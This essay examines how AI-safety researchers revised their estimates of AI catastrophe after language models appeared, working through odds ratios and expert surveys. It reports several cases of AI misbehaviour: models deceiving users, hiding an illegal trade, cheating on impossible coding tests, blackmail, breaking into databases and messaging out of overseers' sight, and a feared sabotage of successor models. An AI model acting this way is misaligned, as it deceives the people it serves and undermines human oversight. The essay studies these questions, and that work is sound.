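*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* comes closer to the update that Barnett recommends. It reports that the writer's P(doom) fell over about five years, "primarily because of properties of LLMs" and progress in aligning them. It still guesses that alignment research is only 10–20% complete and will probably not finish before superintelligence arrives.

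### Dalrymple's change of mind

David Dalrymple's estimate fell the most of any in the table. Until 2026 Dalrymple, known online as davidad, directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme planned to contain powerful AI that nobody could trust, and to release only products that came with a mathematical proof that they met their specification.

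According to Transformer, David "davidad" Dalrymple put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40–50% before January 2026. That month he lowered it to 5–8%, without assuming further progress in alignment research. He and Vals discussed the lower figure, which he still called unacceptable, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*.

Dalrymple's views had already reversed once. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at eight and grew up expecting superintelligent machines to be wise. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero changed his mind. It learned Go without studying human games and beat an earlier version that had learned from them. He concluded that a machine could become a formidable strategist without absorbing any human values.

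He then tested each new language model for signs of wisdom. He found none until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to be heading in the right direction.

In *Dialogue*, a January 2026 conversation with Gabriel Alfour, he argued that the best models had come to understand what it means to be good, rather than just mirroring human values. He placed the change between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He said his observations were "vastly more likely" under the view he held from 1999 to 2012, that intelligence would bring morality, than under his view from 2016 to 2023, that a system could be intelligent without being moral.

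He still thinks a brilliant strategist without morals could be built, so he has not fully returned to his childhood view. But he said that in practice the most efficient way to build a brilliant strategist involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, which makes it much easier to get the system to behave well. He therefore thinks that knowing human values helps a system care about them.

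He also admitted that models often try to deceive their users, which he blamed on training that rewards them for passing coding tests. He said nobody had given Claude a lot of power and watched it do good. His evidence was that it seemed to have "a pretty strong and human-compatible sense of morality". That is mostly evidence of value competence, so he is the clearest case of someone treating such competence as a reason for a large update.

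By the time of the podcast, his estimate was below 5%, which he divided into five risks of about one percentage point each:

- He could be wrong that AI tends towards wisdom.
- Solar farms could outcompete farms that grow food.
- Someone could use AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon.
- A country could attack with a military AI, wrongly believing that it had the advantage.
- Two powerful but violent coalitions of AIs could go to war.

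Only the first is directly a doubt about how AI acquires values, so his remaining P(doom) is weak evidence of how hard he thinks alignment is.

### The likelihood ratio behind the fall

Dividing the odds of extinction before January 2026 by the odds afterwards gives the combined strength of everything that changed his mind:

| Earlier estimate | Falls to 8% (odds 2:23) | Falls to 5% (odds 1:19) |
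|---|---|---|
| 40% (odds 2:3) | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| 50% (odds 1:1) | 11.5 | 19 |

The odds ratio therefore lies between about 8 and 19, and the midpoints of his two ranges, 45% and 6.5%, give about 12. The ratio also depends on the starting date. The podcast's introduction, which an AI model wrote, puts his estimate "in the seventies" in 2022. A fall from 75% to 5% would give an odds ratio of 57, but that would reflect everything he learned in those years.

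When Dalrymple said "vastly more likely", he was comparing two sets of his own beliefs, not extinction with survival. The same change in his extinction estimate requires a larger likelihood ratio under this comparison. Suppose extinction has a 3% chance if his older beliefs are right and a 60% chance if his newer ones are. An overall estimate of 45% then implies a 26% chance that the older beliefs are right, and an estimate of 6.5% implies a 94% chance. Moving from the first estimate to the second requires evidence that favours the older beliefs by about 43 to 1, so "vastly" is about right if the evidence is that strong.

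However, the factor of 12 can't all be attributed to value competence, because Dalrymple gave several other reasons for optimism. One was based on experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began praising Hitler. He inferred that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single direction, so training in one virtue should also strengthen the others. He also pointed to falling scores on tests of misaligned behaviour, and argued that companies can't easily sell a misaligned product and that progress has been gradual enough that no single system is far ahead of the rest.

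He also argued that if 20 AIs work together and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying its users on a given day, a majority will practically never do so at once. This is correct if they fail independently, but copies of one model may well fail together.

All of this rests on his belief that moral truths exist and that minds converge on them through reflection. A reader who doesn't share that belief should update less from the same conversations with the models.

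We can split the total ratio of 12 by taking shares of its logarithm. If value competence supplied half of the evidence, its own ratio would be the square root of 12, or about 3.5. If it supplied a quarter, its ratio would be about 1.9. Neither share comes from Dalrymple, but even the larger ratio is far below 12.

### Alfour's dissent

Gabriel Alfour, whose projects try to organise people to slow AI down, rejected almost every step of the argument. He argued that neither humans nor models have discovered what good is. If models had, he would expect them to help people write better constitutions, or settle what to do about abortion and eugenics. He thinks a model can learn how people understand good more easily than it can learn what good is.

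This objection hardly affects value competence, which only requires a model to judge as a thoughtful person would. But it challenges Dalrymple's further claim that a model with human-level moral judgement will improve on that judgement by reflecting.

Alfour also found Claude Opus very deceptive and expected a society of a million copies to keep lying to him. He thought sounding moral in conversation was a poor test anyway. He argued that much of what people know about being good is in their institutions, and that most individual humans would be terrible rulers if given great power.

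Alfour also questioned Dalrymple's reliability as a witness. Dalrymple had said that his confidence returned "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". Alfour replied that he had expected this to happen, because long exposure to anything changes a person's associations, tastes and sense of whose opinion matters. If many hours with a fluent model would persuade people that it is good whether or not it is, their change of mind is almost no evidence that it is good.

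Dalrymple accepted much of this. He said he would have stayed away from language models if he had only wanted to protect his own judgement. On the podcast he called his evidence so empirical "that I can't even transfer the evidence" and encouraged listeners to test models for themselves. Other people therefore have little reason to adopt his ratio just because he holds it.

Alfour and Dalrymple also discussed what would count as progress. Alfour's examples included reliable solutions to coordination problems, knowledge of how to raise children well, and commonly known answers to some old moral dilemmas. Dalrymple predicted that confusion about the classic dilemmas will be largely gone by 2032. One reader of their conversation raised the caring reply.

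### Can weak models say anything about strong ones?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. Shortly before, he had argued that developers' ordinary methods were already aligning AI with their intentions.

One of his examples was a test in which a model playing a stock trader makes an illegal trade under pressure from its managers and then hides it. The rate of such conduct fell to nearly 0% when the instructions clearly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they clearly encouraged it. He concluded that the model had been guessing what its managers wanted. He also cited researchers who trained a model using a lie detector inside it, which cut its lies from 25% to 5%. He said that models that reason in readable text had not been caught planning to take over the world.

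Critics responded by citing cases where models misbehaved. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when the instructions asked it to report the problem instead. Another critic shared a conversation in which ChatGPT invented quotations from a scanned document. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document, got a related failure and said it changed his view a bit, though he thought the model was unreliable rather than scheming.

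Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, agrees with him about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that most of them are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection and what a median human would want, he would find the choice close and probably pick Claude. But he thinks developers have not yet faced the problems that might make alignment hard.

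People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they will lose that check when its work becomes too complicated to follow. Current misbehaviour is also easy to recognise. Hubinger thinks a model that resorts to blackmail is imitating the villainous AIs of fiction, but that a more capable one might imitate its best guess at a real misaligned superintelligence, which would hide its intentions much better.

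In early 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three causes:

| Cause | Estimate in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned system | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Only the easy version has appeared |
| Long tasks in the real world reward seeking power and resources | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely tested |

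If we take the midpoints of the 2024 estimates and treat the causes as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 37%. The good news about pretraining cut the odds of the first cause by more than half, to 3%, but that change alone lowers the total only to 34%, because most of Hubinger's worry was always about later training.

Garriga-Alonso answered that developers can survive many failures and learn from each, as engineers do with bridges. He argued that an aligned model can help to align a slightly smarter one, and that the new model is less capable than its teacher for most of its training, so developers have time to set its values early. He added that the pretraining text contains no examples of a real misaligned superintelligence to imitate. He also thought that some predictions from the older pessimistic picture had failed, such as that AI would pass through the range of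 human intelligence in minutes and would always behave like a ruthless optimiser.

Hubinger said the main hope was to use each model to help train the next, and he thought this had a reasonable chance of working. He worried about sabotage, because a misaligned model that developers use to design its successor can quietly align the successor with itself and doesn't need to seize power. He also argued that exponential progress widens the gap between each model and the next. A commenter who had worked on an index of AI capabilities disagreed, because models improve by a roughly constant amount each year on that index. Hubinger preferred two other measures, the length of tasks that models can complete and AI companies' revenue, both of which have grown exponentially. No one has shown which of these three measures best tracks how hard it is for one model to supervise another.

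Much of this disagreement comes down to one probability: if aligning superhuman AI is hard, how likely is it that today's models would already show the difficulty? Suppose that good behaviour in current models has a 90% chance if alignment is easy, and the same chance if it is hard but the difficulty stays hidden for now. If the difficulty already shows, good behaviour has only a 20% chance. Its likelihood ratio in favour of "easy" is then:

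| Chance that a hard problem would already show | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.1 |

Garriga-Alonso's argument fits the first row and Hubinger's fits the last. Further examples of today's chatbots behaving well can't show which row is right. Tests on systems whose work people can no longer check would be much more informative, especially if the researchers had another way to find out the truth.

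Leike's position falls between the two. In *Alignment is not solved* he wrote that developers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, he expects improving a model to feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. But he thinks people can leave aligning a superintelligence to a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, provided they trust it more than themselves to do it well. Such a model would be about as capable as people, so evidence from current models bears on it much more directly than on a superintelligence.

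### More worried by models that know better

The forecaster Liam Robins raised his estimate partly because models knowingly misbehave. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (August 2026), he assigned probabilities to 11 claims that would each undercut the case for doom, from "AGI isn't coming soon" to "unaligned ASI will spare us", and combined the probabilities.

Robins became more doubtful that intelligence yields moral goodness. Models had grown more intelligent over the year but still did things they admitted were morally wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases and sending each other messages that human overseers couldn't see. Their understanding of human values made this misconduct more worrying to him, since ignorance could no longer explain it. Even so, he called this evidence "fairly weak".

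His headline figure rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, a sixfold increase in the odds. Very little of that increase came from new evidence. The estimate he built from the 11 claims rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. In 2025 he had divided this estimate by more than ten to allow for other considerations, such as the long history of failed predictions of doom. By 2026 he thought most of this cut had been a mistake.

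He kept an adjustment for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Their median estimate in mid-2026 was a 0.88% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and he gave it a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Putting the old 37.5% into the same formula gives 15.5%. So only about 2 of the 14 points came from changes in his views on the 11 claims, and the other 12 came from the new method. The 2 points are the net result of some views becoming more hopeful and others less. He had become more hopeful that people would notice a dangerous AI in time, because smaller incidents had already prompted companies and officials to act.

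### What surveys of experts found

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment is before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The question covers much more than alignment failure. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad. The group also leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and strongly towards putting more into preventing people from seizing power with AI. This might mean that some of them now think alignment is easier, but it could equally mean that they consider the risk of people seizing power neglected.

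AI researchers in general give lower figures. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer to the most direct question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the group's 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, which used almost identical questions. The median answer has been at least 5% on every question about extinction or similar outcomes. The 2022 survey came before ChatGPT and the 2023 one after GPT-4, so the typical researcher did not become much less worried when models with a good grasp of human values arrived. But the median can miss small changes when people answer in round numbers. If many respondents privately moved from 6% to 4%, they might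 all still write 5%.

The group surveyed researchers again in 2024, but had not released the results when it wrote the *FAQ*. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human opinion. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Someone could hold that policy view at almost any level of P(doom).

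Superforecasters remain far less worried than either group, although *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* notes that their estimates have risen since earlier rounds of the same survey.

### Why averages can hide an update

P(doom) also depends on timelines, so shorter timelines can cancel out good news about alignment in survey answers. Someone might give a 25% chance of catastrophe from superhuman AI this century in both 2020 and 2026, but raise the chance that such AI arrives from 60% to 95%. Their implied chance of catastrophe if it arrives would have fallen from about 42% to 26%.

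The sample also changed. AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The group checked whether people already worried about AI were driving the result, and found that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This supports the 2023 figure, but it can't show how any individual's estimate changed.

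Selection affects smaller groups much more. At a public event at Harvard about the danger from AI, the audience's mean answer before the discussion was 50.5%, on a question adapted from the one that produced 16.2% among researchers. The Summit's attendees had also chosen to work on existential risk, and one critic thought the invitees represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject.

Reassured people may also leave the field, as Garriga-Alonso did. If 100 safety researchers all start with an estimate of 30%, and 20 of them drop to 5% and leave, the original group's average falls to 25%, but a survey of the remaining 80 would still show an average of 30%.

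Alarm gets more attention than reassurance. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a senior safety researcher then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, and news outlets around the world covered the statement. Kohout's *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026) links it to Hubinger's account on X. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collected higher figures, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without an earlier estimate of the same quantity, we can't tell from figures like these whether language models made anyone more or less worried.

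A survey could measure the update much better by asking the same people every year how likely AI more capable than people is to act as intended, assuming someone builds it. It could also ask what they would have answered if chatbots had turned out fluent but very bad at ethics.
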